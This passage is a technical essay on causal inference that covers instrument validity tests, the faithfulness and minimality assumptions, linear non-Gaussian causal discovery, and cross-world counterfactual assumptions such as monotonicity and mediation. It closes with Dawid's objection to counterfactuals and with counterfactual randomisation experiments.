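Data cannot confirm that an instrument is valid, because for any data that a valid instrument could produce, Kitagawa's construction gives a model that produces the same data with an invalid instrument. A correct test of validity can therefore return only "no" or "unidentifiable". When each variable has two values, the distributions that violate Pearl's rule form an open set and all the others form a closed set, so a test can bound the chance of wrongly declaring an instrument invalid.

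Bhadane and colleagues apply their method to a narrower question, whether Pearl's inequality would hold if an experimenter set the instrument. The answer can be yes, but that means only that the inequality holds. Their test first checks whether every value of the instrument occurs. If one never does, the answer is "unidentifiable", because nobody knows what would happen under that value. Otherwise, the test goes on to the inequality.

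Bhadane and colleagues use the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, with an applicant's sex as the instrument, the choice of department as the treatment and admission as the outcome. For sex to be a valid instrument, it must, among other things, have affected admission only through the choice of department, which means that departments did not discriminate. They conclude that the data satisfy the inequality. But none of the six departments received more than a third of either sex's applications, so no sum could exceed two thirds. The inequality would have held even if every department had rejected all the women and admitted all the men.

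### What surviving a test is worth

The Berkeley data could not have failed the test, so passing it is no evidence that the instrument is valid. When failure is possible, a pass is some evidence of validity, because it rules out some of the ways the instrument could have been invalid. The more probable those ways were, the stronger the evidence.

Suppose an investigator gives a binary instrument a 50 percent chance of being valid and thinks that, if it is invalid, the data could be anything. More precisely, the four shares in each arm are then a random draw in which all combinations are equally likely. One can calculate that 20 percent of such draws violate Pearl's inequality. With enough data to be sure of a pass, the probability of validity rises to

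0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.56

Kitagawa's inequalities are harder to satisfy. Even if the investigator uses the data to determine which arm takes the drug more often, 80 percent of the draws fail them. If the initial 50 percent is the probability that validity and monotonicity both hold, a pass raises that probability to 83 percent.

These figures probably overstate how well the tests detect invalid instruments, because real invalid instruments are not random draws. Investigators choose instruments that seem plausible, so the most likely flaw is a modest direct effect or a weak common cause, which often violates none of the inequalities. In the trial with the nurses, Kitagawa's test misses any benefit from extra care of up to 50 percentage points. If an investigator already thought a larger benefit was impossible, they would learn nothing about the nurses when the instrument passed the test.

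More data will not solve this problem. A larger trial makes it more certain that the inequalities hold. But a valid instrument and a data-equivalent invalid one give every possible data set the same probability, so the trial does not change the odds between those two models.

Further support has to come from a different kind of check. *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (Danieli, Nevo and colleagues, 2025) describes the checks that investigators typically run on instruments as tests with negative controls, like the deaths before the influenza season in the vaccine study. For example, draft eligibility should not predict anything about men's lives before the draft. If it did, eligibility and later earnings would probably share a cause. But passing this test would not show whether eligible men later stayed in college to avoid service, which could have raised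 their earnings independently of military service.

A study's design can rule out rival explanations that its data cannot. If the patients assigned to no drug receive a placebo, and the nurses do not know who has which pill, the nurses have no way to give one arm more care than the other.

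## Faithfulness and non-Gaussian noise: reading causal direction from observations

Investigators who adjust for confounders or use an instrument already know which variable is the treatment and which is the outcome. In other studies, the causal direction is uncertain. People who are often tired tend to be in worse health, but an observer may not know whether fatigue harms health or poor health causes fatigue. Researchers in causal discovery try to infer the direction from observations alone, by looking for statistical patterns that some causal graphs produce and others do not. Inferring the graph from these patterns requires further assumptions. Faithfulness is the best known, and the assumption of non-Gaussian noise can sometimes replace it.

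### Chains, forks and colliders

Suppose that A is associated with B and B with C, that A and C have no direct effect on each other, and that there are no hidden common causes. The possible graphs are

- two chains, A → B → C and A ← B ← C
- a fork, A ← B → C
- a collider, A → B ← C

In the chains and the fork, A and C are associated, but they become independent once we know B. If rain causes accidents only by making roads wet, knowing whether it rained doesn't help us predict accidents on roads we already know are wet.

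A collider produces the opposite pattern. Suppose influenza and food poisoning each affect 10 percent of people, independently, and people have a fever exactly when they have at least one of them. In the whole population, knowing who has influenza doesn't help us predict who has food poisoning. But among people with a fever, only 10 percent of those with influenza have food poisoning, while everyone without influenza has it.

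The causal Markov condition extends these rules to larger graphs by requiring every variable to be independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. A structural causal model without feedback satisfies the condition if its background factors are independent of one another, so the investigator must rule out hidden common causes or add them to the graph. Under this condition, each graph implies certain independences, and faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no others.

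With both assumptions, an investigator who finds that A and C are independent, but dependent given B, can conclude that A and C both cause B. If A and C are dependent, but independent given B, the two chains and the fork all remain possible. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl found the general rule that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they directly connect the same pairs of variables and share every collider whose two causes are not directly connected.

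A collider can also help to orient other arrows. Suppose that a fourth variable, D, is associated with B but independent of A and C given B. If D caused B, then A and D would be dependent given B, because both would be causes of B. So B must cause D, and the investigator can predict from observations alone that changing B in an experiment would change D.

### A cancelled effect

Suppose that a drug improves health directly but also causes fatigue, which harms health. Let X be the dose, M fatigue and Y health, each measured from its average, with

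- M = 0.75X + noise
- Y = 0.6X − 0.8M + noise

The dose and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. One more unit of the drug directly improves health by 0.6. It also increases fatigue by 0.75, which changes health by 0.75 × (−0.8) = −0.6. The total effect is zero, so dose and health are independent even though the graph has an arrow from dose to health.

Among people with the same level of fatigue, dose and health have a correlation of 0.43. An investigator who assumes faithfulness therefore infers a collider, with dose and health both causing fatigue. This conclusion omits the drug's direct effect on health and reverses the arrow between fatigue and health.

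More data would not reveal the mistake. If dose and health were independent, health had a variance of 1.64, and fatigue followed the equation

M = 0.75X − 0.49Y + noise

with a noise variance of 0.61, the three variables would have the same distribution as in the original model. But the two models make different predictions about a treatment that lowers fatigue by one unit. It would improve health by 0.8 in the original model and have no effect on health in the other.

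Knowing the order of events would solve the problem. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) explain in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that if an investigator knew the dose came first, then fatigue, then health, they could check each arrow separately. In the example, health depends on the dose given fatigue, and on fatigue given the dose, so the investigator could detect both arrows into health without assuming faithfulness.

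Cancellation can also happen by design. In an example from *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, opening a window lets in cold air but also makes a thermostat turn up the heating, so the room temperature stays the same. Faithfulness can also fail without cancellation, when one variable is an exact copy of another. Suppose the temperature in Celsius affects both ice cream sales and water use, which are independent given that temperature. A graph might show the same temperature in Fahrenheit as a separate variable with no effect on either. Sales and water use are then also independent given the Fahrenheit temperature, which the graph does not imply.

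### How rare exact violations are

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. In the example, the direct effect has to equal exactly 0.6. If we plot the three coefficients as a point in a cube, the points where the effects cancel form a surface, which has no volume, or "measure zero". Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved in 1993 that violations of faithfulness have measure zero in every linear model with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Meek proved the same for networks of variables with finitely many values in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (1995).

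*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* extends this defence to networks of any kind. It shows that faithful distributions are open and dense under a strict notion of closeness, where two distributions are close only if they give nearly the same probability to every event. But in the weak topology, which determines what tests can verify, the faithful distributions are not open in general. They are open under certain restrictions, for example if all the conditional densities share a limit on their height and on how fast they change.

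Under such restrictions, an investigator who knows the graph can verify faithfulness, because it is then a list of claims that certain associations are not exactly zero, much like the claim that a coin is biased. But that investigator no longer needs faithfulness to find the graph. Without the graph, faithfulness cannot be verified, because the same distribution can be faithful to one graph and unfaithful to another, as in the drug example.

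Lin and Zhang (2018) also object, in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, that infinitely many assumptions fail only on a set of measure zero, so this property is not a reason to choose faithfulness over the others.

### Near-violations

A more practical problem is that effects may almost cancel. Suppose the drug's direct effect is 0.61 instead of 0.6. The model is now faithful, but the correlation between dose and health is only 0.008. In a study of 10,000 people, a standard test at the 5 percent level would miss this correlation 88 percent of the time, and the investigator would again conclude that health affects fatigue. The study would need about 130,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation, and 13 million if the direct effect were 0.601.

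James Robins, Richard Scheines, Peter Spirtes and Larry Wasserman proved in 2003 that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, some causal inference methods are pointwise consistent under the Markov condition and faithfulness, but none is uniformly consistent. This means that no sample size chosen in advance can guarantee a low chance of error.

In a randomised trial, an effect too small to detect is usually too small to matter. In the drug example, however, missing a tiny correlation leads the investigator to the wrong conclusion about an effect of −0.8. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2010), in *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification*, therefore deny that such data can give a useful range for a policy's effect, which may be zero or large depending on the direction of one arrow.

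One response is to strengthen the faithfulness assumption. In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes (2003) assume that every correlation or partial correlation the graph does not force to be zero is larger in absolute value than some positive number λ. This makes uniformly consistent inference possible however small λ is, and they argue that something close to it is also necessary. But the stronger assumption excludes a set of models with positive volume, so it can't be defended on the grounds that the excluded models have measure zero.

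Uhler and colleagues calculated how large that volume can be. They considered linear models with Gaussian noise of variance 1 and each coefficient drawn at random between −1 and 1. For three kinds of graph, they proved lower bounds on the share of models that violate the stronger assumption. The table gives these bounds for λ = 0.01. A tree has only one path between any two variables. In a single loop, the connections form one ring, though the arrows do not all point the same way round. In the last kind of graph, one variable affects another through many separate intermediaries.

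| Number of variables | Tree | Single loop | Many intermediaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| 10 | 9% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 17% | 85% | over 99.9% |

They also simulated random graphs with 10 variables, each connected to two others on average. About 90 percent of these models violated the assumption for λ = 0.01, and about 70 percent violated it even for λ = 0.001.

The share of violations that comes from weak effects, which matter less, depends on the graph. When Uhler and colleagues excluded small coefficients, violations became much rarer in trees and somewhat rarer in single loops. The exclusion made hardly any difference in graphs with many paths, because large effects can nearly cancel too.

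These shares depend on drawing the coefficients uniformly, and real coefficients may be distributed differently. They also include any model in which even one correlation in the graph is too small. That correlation may not affect the arrow the investigator cares about, so the chance of getting any particular arrow wrong may be much lower. Even so, an investigator can't dismiss near-violations as negligible, which is possible for exact violations.

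### Conclusions that reverse as data accumulate

A larger study may force the investigator to reverse an arrow. Suppose the drug's direct effect is 0.61, and a minor infection, unrelated to dose or fatigue, changes health by 0.01. With 10,000 people, the tests will probably miss the weak correlations of dose and infection with health, and the investigator will conclude that health affects fatigue. With a million people, the tests will almost certainly detect both. Infection and fatigue are then independent of each other, but each is connected to health, and they become dependent given health. This pattern indicates a collider at health, so the investigator now concludes that fatigue affects health.

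Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove that every consistent method is subject to such reversals if the truth may be any linear Gaussian network or any network of discrete variables. They start with a distribution for which one direction is correct. With enough data, a consistent method is very likely to choose that direction, and at the same sample size it is almost as likely to choose it for any distribution close enough to the first. One of these nearby distributions comes from a network with the opposite arrow, so with more data the method must change its answer. Repeating the argument gives a third distribution, for which the method is likely to give both earlier answers in turn before changing again.

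Each reversal uses one more variable that so far seems unconnected to the rest. Since there are always unmeasured variables with no noticeable correlation to the measured ones, there is no practical limit to the number of possible reversals. Reversals are possible even when the association is strong, because the proof holds for effects of any size.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also tested four published algorithms on simulated data from one fixed model, with 100 samples at each sample size. Three switched from the correct arrow to the reversed one and back as the sample size grew. The fourth did the same after a slight change to the coefficients.

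They recommend methods that reverse their conclusions no more often than necessary, rather than abandoning causal discovery, because consistent methods cannot avoid all reversals. These are also the methods that prefer graphs with fewer arrows. The recommendation gives an investigator a reason to choose one algorithm over another, but no way to know whether the next study will overturn a given arrow.

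### The part of faithfulness that data can test

Some violations of faithfulness leave a pattern that no faithful graph could produce. Suppose that each clinic in a city stocks one of two equally effective brands of vaccine, and that people decide whether to get vaccinated without regard to brand. The clinic's choice of brand affects which vaccine a patient receives (brand one, brand two or none), and this affects the risk of infection. But the clinic's choice is independent of infection, both overall and given the vaccine received. Under faithfulness, the first independence would imply that the vaccine received is a collider and the second that it isn't, so faithfulness must be false.

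In 2008 Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes split faithfulness into weaker conditions and showed that data can test some of them if the investigator assumes the rest. In the vaccine example, the investigator assumes the Markov condition and also that directly connected variables are always dependent. Given these assumptions, the two independences contradict the rest of faithfulness. The standard PC algorithm infers graphs from tests of independence. A cautious version of it looks for such contradictions and leaves the direction of the arrows undecided where it finds one. Bhadane and colleagues mention this use of a third verdict as a forerunner of their own tests.

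Even this kind of violation can be detected only as the sample size goes to infinity. If one brand were very slightly more effective than the other, the clinic's choice would affect infection and the model would be faithful, so no test on a finite sample can establish the violation with a bounded chance of error.

The drug example is worse, because it produces no contradiction. The collider graph implies exactly the independence that the data contain, while the true graph implies none. Pearl's Minimality condition rules out such cases. It requires that no other graph imply all the true graph's independences plus additional ones that all hold in the data. Lin and Zhang credit Zhang with observing in 2013 that this condition is the untestable core of faithfulness and that data can test the rest.

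### Choosing where to fail

Lin and Zhang assume only the Markov condition and independent samples, then ask what is the best performance any method could achieve. Learning theorists usually add assumptions until some method converges to the truth in every remaining case, which Lin and Zhang think is backwards. No method can succeed in every case under their weaker assumptions, because the drug model and its collider rival produce the same data, so they ask in which cases a method should fail.

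Allowing failure only in a negligible set of cases does not answer it. Suppose a method chooses the collider whenever dose and health are independent, except for one distribution, for which it chooses the full graph. The method fails for a single collider model, which is negligible, and succeeds for one model with cancelling effects. But if we change that second model's coefficients slightly, in a way that keeps the effects cancelling, the method chooses the collider, which is the wrong graph.

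Lin and Zhang therefore also require that a method still succeed after small changes in the distribution. They prove that, for variables with finitely many values, if a method meets this requirement and converges in almost all cases, it fails whenever the true graph violates Minimality, just as a method designed to assume Minimality would.

Lin and Zhang's argument justifies acting as if Minimality were true, but it isn't evidence that Minimality is true. If a drug's effects do cancel, an investigator who follows their advice will draw the wrong graph however much data they collect. The investigator could avoid this error by refusing to choose between data-equivalent graphs. But a graph that connects every pair of variables, with arrows following any ordering of the variables, fits every distribution. An investigator who ruled out none of these graphs would never learn the direction of any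 arrow from independences. Whether to accept Lin and Zhang's advice therefore depends on whether a method that is usually right in the long run is better than one that gives no answer.

Lin expects continuous variables to be harder, because independence given a continuous variable is difficult to test. He conjectures that even if all densities are smooth, no such test converges in almost all cases. The September 2026 version of *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* reaches a positive result under stronger restrictions. If the conditional densities share a limit on their height and rate of change, a consistent test of independence exists, and the PC algorithm with that test converges for an open and dense set of networks.

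### Noise that does not follow a bell curve

With only two variables, independences can never reveal the direction of an arrow, but the shape of the noise sometimes can. Suppose that patients' pain, X, is one unit above or below average with equal probability, and that their sleeplessness is

Y = X + N

where N is also 1 or −1 with equal probability and is independent of X. The four combinations are equally likely.

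| Pain (X) | Noise (N) | Sleeplessness (Y) | X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Now suppose an investigator models pain as a linear effect of sleeplessness. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, and the last column shows the remainder. It is 0 when sleeplessness is 2 or −2 but never when sleeplessness is 0, so it depends on Y and cannot be independent noise. Only the equation from pain to sleeplessness fits. If X and N had followed bell curves with equal variance, the remainder would have been independent of Y, and both directions would have fitted equally well.

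Shohei Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that the same idea identifies the whole graph for any number of variables. Their proof assumes linear equations without feedback, independent non-Gaussian noise terms, and no hidden common causes, but it does not assume faithfulness. If the noise in the drug example were non-Gaussian, the collider model would still leave a remainder uncorrelated with health, but the remainder would not be independent of health, so the investigator could reject the model.

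Konstantin Genin and Conor Mayo-Wilson strengthened this result in 2020. They showed that causal direction in such models is decidable if one variable directly affects the other, as Genin reports in *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models* (2021). A method can suspend judgement until the data are clear to avoid the reversals that Kelly and Mayo-Wilson describe.

Finding the direction of the arrow is like finding whether a coin's bias is below or above 0.5. Models with opposite arrows can come arbitrarily close as the effect weakens or the noise approaches a Gaussian distribution. They would meet only where there is no effect or the noise is exactly Gaussian, and the assumptions exclude both cases. As with the coin, nobody can say in advance how much data the method will need. If the noise is a sum of many small influences, it may be so close to Gaussian that the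 method can never determine the direction in practice.

A randomised trial has the same limit, because the treatment's effect may be arbitrarily small. So if the assumptions of the linear non-Gaussian model are true, observations can establish causal direction in much the same sense as a trial can. But a trial does not require linearity or the absence of hidden common causes.

### What hidden common causes change

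Suppose that X and Y may have a hidden common cause, and let E, F and G be independent non-Gaussian variables. We observe

- X = E + F
- Y = 0.6E + G

In one model, a hidden variable E causes both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. In another, a hidden variable F causes both, and X raises Y by 0.6 per unit. F also lowers Y directly by 0.6 per unit, which exactly cancels its effect through X. The two models give the same data, even though X affects Y only in the second.

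Faithfulness excludes the second model. Genin cites a 2020 proof by Saber Salehkaleybar and colleagues that, in faithful linear non-Gaussian models, the data determine which observed variables affect which others, directly or indirectly. The data may still not determine the size of these effects. For example, if Y = 0.6E + 0.9F + G, the effect of X on Y could be 0.6 or 0.9, depending on which of E and F is the hidden common cause.

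However, Genin proves that direction is no longer decidable, even with faithfulness. In his original model, each one-unit increase in X raises Y by one unit, and there are no hidden common causes. In each of a series of rival models, Y raises X by the same amount. A hidden variable raises Y by one unit and directly lowers X by slightly less than one unit, say 0.99, so its direct effect on X nearly cancels its effect through Y. Another hidden common cause has a nearly Gaussian distribution. Every rival is faithful and has non-Gaussian noise, but as the cancellation becomes more exact and the noise approaches a Gaussian, the distribution of X and Y converges to that of the original model. A method that eventually gives the right answer for the original model must therefore, at some sample size, be likely to give the wrong answer for some of the rivals.

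His results for the different cases are

| | No hidden common causes | Hidden common causes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Decidable | Decidable in the limit, with no bound on error |
| Not necessarily faithful | Decidable | Not identified |

Genin suggested that excluding noise with a Gaussian component might make causal direction decidable again. A variable has such a component if it is the sum of two independent parts, one of which follows a bell curve. In 2024, Genin and Mayo-Wilson proved a version of this for faithful models, assuming that no combination of the noise terms has a Gaussian component and that the investigator knows upper limits on the number of hidden variables and the size of the coefficients.

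The new assumption is somewhat plausible, because a quantity that cannot exceed fixed limits has no Gaussian component. But no test can verify or refute it, because tiny changes to a distribution can add or remove a Gaussian component. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of a billionth of a unit gives any variable such a component, and cutting off the extreme tails of a Gaussian distribution removes it. Support for the assumption has to come from knowing that the quantities are bounded.

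### Checking the assumptions of the linear non-Gaussian model

Non-Gaussian noise is the easiest of the three main assumptions to support with data. An investigator can verify it if the equations are linear and there are no hidden common causes. A sequence of Gaussian distributions can converge only to another Gaussian or to a single value, so enough data will distinguish noise of any other shape from Gaussian noise. Data cannot refute the assumption, however, because non-Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily close to Gaussian.

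Genin proves that, in faithful linear non-Gaussian models with a known limit on the coefficients, an investigator can verify that the data require a hidden variable. The absence of hidden common causes is therefore refutable, but it isn't verifiable, because a hidden common cause may have an arbitrarily weak effect. Causal direction would be decidable if the investigator knew exactly how many hidden variables the data required, but a claim about the exact number is neither verifiable nor refutable when that number is above zero.

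These results depend on linearity. If the equations can take any form, data on two variables can neither verify nor refute the absence of hidden common causes, just as patient records cannot show whether there is unmeasured confounding.

Linearity itself is harder to check. If there are no hidden common causes, an investigator can reject every linear model with coefficients below a known limit by finding that the remainder depends on the predictor in both directions. But a good fit doesn't show that the true equations are linear. The data on pain and sleeplessness also fit a nonlinear model in which sleeplessness affects pain. In that model, pain is high when sleeplessness is 2, low when it is −2, and decided by a coin toss when it is 0. This produces the same four combinations with the same probabilities, without any hidden common cause.

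So linearity, like the validity of an instrument, cannot be verified, and data can reveal only some violations of it. The conclusion that pain causes sleeplessness depends on ruling out the coin-toss model, and the observations cannot rule it out. An experiment with a painkiller could distinguish the two models, because reducing pain would improve sleep only in the linear one, but it would also establish the causal direction without assuming linearity.

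## Assumptions about what would have happened to the same individual

An experiment with a painkiller can show whether pain disturbs sleep, but not how one patient would have slept on the same night both with the painkiller and without it. Cross-world assumptions relate such outcomes to each other.

Two of these assumptions are common in practice. Monotonicity, the assumption that a treatment never harms anyone, lets an investigator calculate how many people the treatment saves. Cross-world independence lets an investigator separate the part of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the rest.

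### Monotonicity

In the discussion of instruments, monotonicity concerned how an assignment affects the treatment people take. Here it concerns how the treatment affects the outcome: for every individual, Y_1 is at least as good as Y_0. If so, everyone who would live without the drug would also live with it, and any difference between the two survival rates consists entirely of people whom the drug saves:

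probability of necessity and sufficiency = P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1)

Wang and colleagues point out that if there is also no unmeasured confounding, patient records alone supply both probabilities.

Data can contradict the consequences of monotonicity. If a drug never kills, each patient's actual outcome is at least as good as Y_0 and at most as good as Y_1, whichever treatment they took. The survival rate in the records must therefore lie between the rate if no one took the drug and the rate if everyone did. If the drug never saves anyone, the two bounds swap.

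In the drug example, the trial alone refutes the claim that the drug never kills, because survival is lower with the drug (25 percent) than without it (40 percent). The trial alone does not refute the claim that the drug never saves anyone, but the trial and the records together do. If the drug saved nobody, prescribing it to some patients could not raise survival above 40 percent, yet the records show that 44.2 percent survived when physicians did so.

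Data on treatment and survival can't test monotonicity any further. If the survival rate in the records is no lower than the trial's untreated rate and no higher than its treated rate, some model in which the drug kills nobody fits all the data. Measuring more variables adds tests, because the same order must then hold in every subgroup. A trial that recorded blood pressure would have refuted both claims without the records, because the drug helps hypertensive patients on average and harms the others.

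A false assumption can also pass. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, use an example in which a treatment reverses everyone's outcome. With survival as the outcome, 70 percent of people would live only with the treatment and 30 percent would live only without it. One person in five takes it, regardless of which type they are. A harmless treatment could produce the same data:

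| | Live either way | Live only with treatment | Live only without it | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment reverses every outcome | 0% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment harms nobody | 30% | 40% | 0% | 30% |

In both cases, 70 percent survive if everyone gets the treatment, 30 percent survive if nobody does, and 38 percent survive in the records. An investigator who assumes monotonicity will conclude that the treatment saves 40 percent of people and kills none. If the first row is true, the treatment kills 30 percent, and every treated patient who dies would have lived without it. Only a further measurement that distinguished the types could reveal this.

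### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug affects survival partly by changing blood pressure and partly in other ways. Let M_0 be the blood pressure a patient would have without the drug, and let Y_{1,m} be the patient's outcome with the drug and with blood pressure held at m. The natural direct effect compares survival without the drug to survival if patients took the drug but each one's blood pressure stayed at M_0. The rest of the drug's total effect is indirect, through blood pressure.

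No ordinary trial puts patients in this situation, because it shows M_0 only in patients who go without the drug and Y_{1,m} only in patients who take it. Investigators bridge the gap by assuming that M_0 is independent of Y_{1,m} for every m. If there is also no confounding of the usual kind, Pearl's mediation formula of 2001 gives survival in the unusual situation as

Σ_m P(M = m without the drug) × P(survival with the drug when M = m)

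The answer can be badly wrong. Suppose half of all patients have high blood pressure with the drug and half have it without the drug, but one tells us nothing about the other. Without the drug, a coin toss decides who lives. With it, half of the patients live only if their blood pressure is high, and half live only if it is low. Which half a patient belongs to is unrelated to their blood pressure on the drug. The formula gives

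1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2

so the direct effect appears to be zero.

But the patients who need high blood pressure to survive the drug may be exactly those who would have had it without the drug. Keeping everyone's blood pressure at M_0 would then save every patient, so the direct effect would be 50 percentage points. If they are instead exactly those who would not have had it, every patient would die, and the direct effect would be minus 50 points. In all three cases, a trial that randomised both the drug and blood pressure would find that half of the patients survive under each combination.

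In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Richardson (2010) object to assuming that M_0 and Y_{1,m} are independent, mainly because no randomised experiment on these variables can test it. Seeing M_0 requires withholding the treatment, while seeing Y_{1,m} requires giving it. They introduce a "minimal" counterfactual model that leaves such assumptions out.

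They also suggest replacing the question with one about a possible experiment. Smoking may cause heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. If nicotine acts only through blood pressure, and nothing else in cigarettes affects blood pressure, then people who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would have a non-smoker's blood pressure while still taking in everything else. A trial of such cigarettes would then measure the direct effect of smoking, meaning the part that doesn't go through blood pressure.

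Analysts often adopt cross-world independence without noticing, by assuming that the background factors in a structural causal model are independent of one another. One factor determines blood pressure both with and without the drug, and another determines survival under every combination of drug and blood pressure. If the two factors are independent, so are M_0 and Y_{1,m}.

Wang and colleagues count how many constraints the assumption of independent background factors adds in a small model with one background characteristic, a treatment and an outcome, each with two values. Seven yes-or-no facts describe an individual: the characteristic, the treatment they would take under each of its two values, and the outcome under each of the four combinations of characteristic and treatment. Specifying the joint distribution of these facts takes 2⁷ − 1 = 127 numbers. Assuming no unmeasured confounding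 reduces this to 123, while assuming independent background factors reduces it to 19. None of the 104 extra constraints is needed to calculate the average effect of the treatment, and most cannot be tested even if the treatment is randomised.

Wang and colleagues observe that many statisticians nevertheless consider it a mild assumption that background factors are independent, but a very strong one that there is no unmeasured confounding. They recommend using structural models and graphs to decide what is plausible, and then working out which assumptions the question requires.

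### Dawid's objection and the replies

In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) went further and argued that inference about the effects of treatments should not use counterfactuals at all. Nobody can observe counterfactuals or check a model of them against data, yet an investigator's conclusions may depend on that model. He called them "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for predicting what a treatment will do.

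In the example of Alice's health score, the scores at each of the two doses had a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the individual effects can be anything from 0 to 2, depending on how the same patient's two scores are correlated. A report that the higher dose helps all patients about equally would therefore rest on the model's assumptions, not on the trial data.

Dawid proposes using decision theory instead. Someone with a headache who is considering aspirin needs to know how likely each outcome is with and without aspirin, and how bad each outcome would be. A trial can supply the probabilities. In the drug example, survival is 40 percent without the drug and 25 percent with it, which is enough to decide against treating a patient about whom nothing else is known. The decision does not depend on how many patients the drug saves and how many more it kills.

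Dawid accepted that counterfactuals are relevant when the question is instead what caused an outcome that has already occurred, as in the bereaved family's case, but warned that the answer may remain ambiguous even with perfect data. De Lara adds that some legal questions require counterfactuals because French law recognises fairness only at the level of the individual.

Pearl's reply, one of seven comments the journal published with the article, used Ohm's law as an example. Suppose someone measures the current through a resistor and the voltage across it, and says that if the current had been twice as large, the voltage would have been too. Nobody can go back and double the current to check. But the same law predicts what will happen if someone doubles the current tomorrow, which is easy to test. Pearl argued that counterfactuals in science are a compact way of expressing such predictions.

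This works for a resistor because its resistance will be much the same tomorrow, as Holland's laboratory approach requires. But a patient who has died cannot be treated again, and the next patient may differ in ways that affect the outcome, so the reply doesn't give empirical content to the claim that the drug would have saved the patient who died.

James Robins and Sander Greenland also defended counterfactuals. One of Dawid's objections was that potential outcomes treat what happens to each patient as fixed in advance. Robins and Greenland had already shown in 1989 that this assumption is not essential, by analysing the probability of causation in a model where an exposure changes a person's risk and chance determines whether the outcome occurs. Robins's later work with Richardson is closer to Dawid's position than this exchange suggests, because it keeps potential outcomes but avoids assumptions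 about them that no experiment could test.

Counterfactuals can also be useful in proving a conclusion that does not involve them. The argument for Pearl's instrument inequality referred to how the same patients would have fared under the opposite assignment, but the inequality contains only shares that a trial can measure.

Whether decisions need counterfactuals depends on what the decision-maker values. A method that Ang Li and Judea Pearl proposed in 2019 gives a separate value to treating each type of person. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) uses this method. If killing a patient is as bad as saving one is good, and the other types count for nothing, only the average effect matters. But suppose a physician thinks that killing a patient is three times as bad as saving one is good. Per 100 patients, the harmless treatment in the table above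 is then worth 40, and the treatment that reverses every outcome is worth 70 − 3 × 30 = −20. The physician should give the first and withhold the second, but no trial of treatment and survival can distinguish them.

Many physicians think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A defender of Dawid could answer that it is unwise to let a decision depend on a number that nobody will ever learn. The statistics do not settle this dispute, which is about values.

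Dawid (2014) still considered the decision-theoretic approach philosophically and mathematically simpler, but did not expect "wholesale conversion" and hoped it would at least help others see familiar topics in a new way. An investigator who uses his approach to learn from patient records must still make a causal assumption, a version of no unmeasured confounding, though a trial can refute this version.

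### Recording a choice and then overriding it

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that experiments can sample some counterfactual distributions, which both sides of this debate had largely assumed was impossible. Its method, counterfactual randomisation, builds on 2015 work by Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl.

In an ordinary trial, nobody finds out what the physician would have prescribed. In the new procedure, the experimenter records that prescription and then assigns the treatment by coin toss. The experimenter therefore learns both which treatment each patient would naturally have received and their outcome under the treatment they were assigned. The results show, for example, how patients who would have gone without the drug fare when they take it.

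With two treatments, an ordinary trial and patient records are enough to work out how patients who prefer one treatment would do on the other. With three, a trial that records preferences before assigning treatments adds information. Suppose that of 100 patients, 20 would choose drug A, 40 drug B and 40 drug C. An ordinary trial shows that 50 of the 100 would live with A, and records show that 15 of the 20 who choose A live. So 35 of the 80 who prefer B or C would live with A, but anywhere from none to all of those 35 could be patients who prefer B. A trial that recorded preferences first would show how many are.

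Another form of the procedure changes the input to one later mechanism and leaves the inputs to the others unchanged. In Raghavan and Bareinboim's example, software issues speeding tickets from traffic footage, and auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours. Colour might also affect speed, since other drivers may react differently to a red car. Randomly assigning cars to drivers would measure both effects together. The auditors instead edit the footage so that a blue car appears red but keeps the speed it had as a blue car.

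The natural direct effect requires this kind of situation, and the auditors observe it without assuming cross-world independence. An experiment with nicotine-free cigarettes would do the same for smoking. Both experiments require separating the ways a treatment acts, which may be impossible if a single molecule both lowers blood pressure and damages the heart.

The procedure also assumes that the patient's or physician's stated choice is the one they would really have made, that asking about it does not affect the outcome, and that the edited pixels carry everything about colour that influences the software. Raghavan and Bareinboim acknowledge that they assume a known causal graph and that the procedure will not be possible in many settings.

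The example of a college illustrates the benefits of the counterfactual measure. The college uses one program to screen applicants for admission and another for scholarships, and it can show both programs the same application under names that suggest different races. In 1,000 simulations, programs trained with fairness measures from ordinary randomised experiments exceeded a 5 percent threshold for discrimination nearly half the time, while programs trained on the counterfactual measure almost always stayed below the threshold.

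Counterfactual data can also improve decisions. In another simulation, someone trying to limit her social media use chooses each evening between her phone and her computer, while the platform exploits her inclinations. She stays within her limit on 65 percent of days if she follows her inclination and 70 percent if she ignores it. If she notes her inclination and chooses the device that works best given it, she succeeds on 75 percent of days. If she also first logs in briefly on a random device and takes into account which advertisements appear, she succeeds on 80 percent. Dawid could accept this result, since she observes both the inclination and the advertisements before she decides.

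### Why the two outcomes remain out of reach

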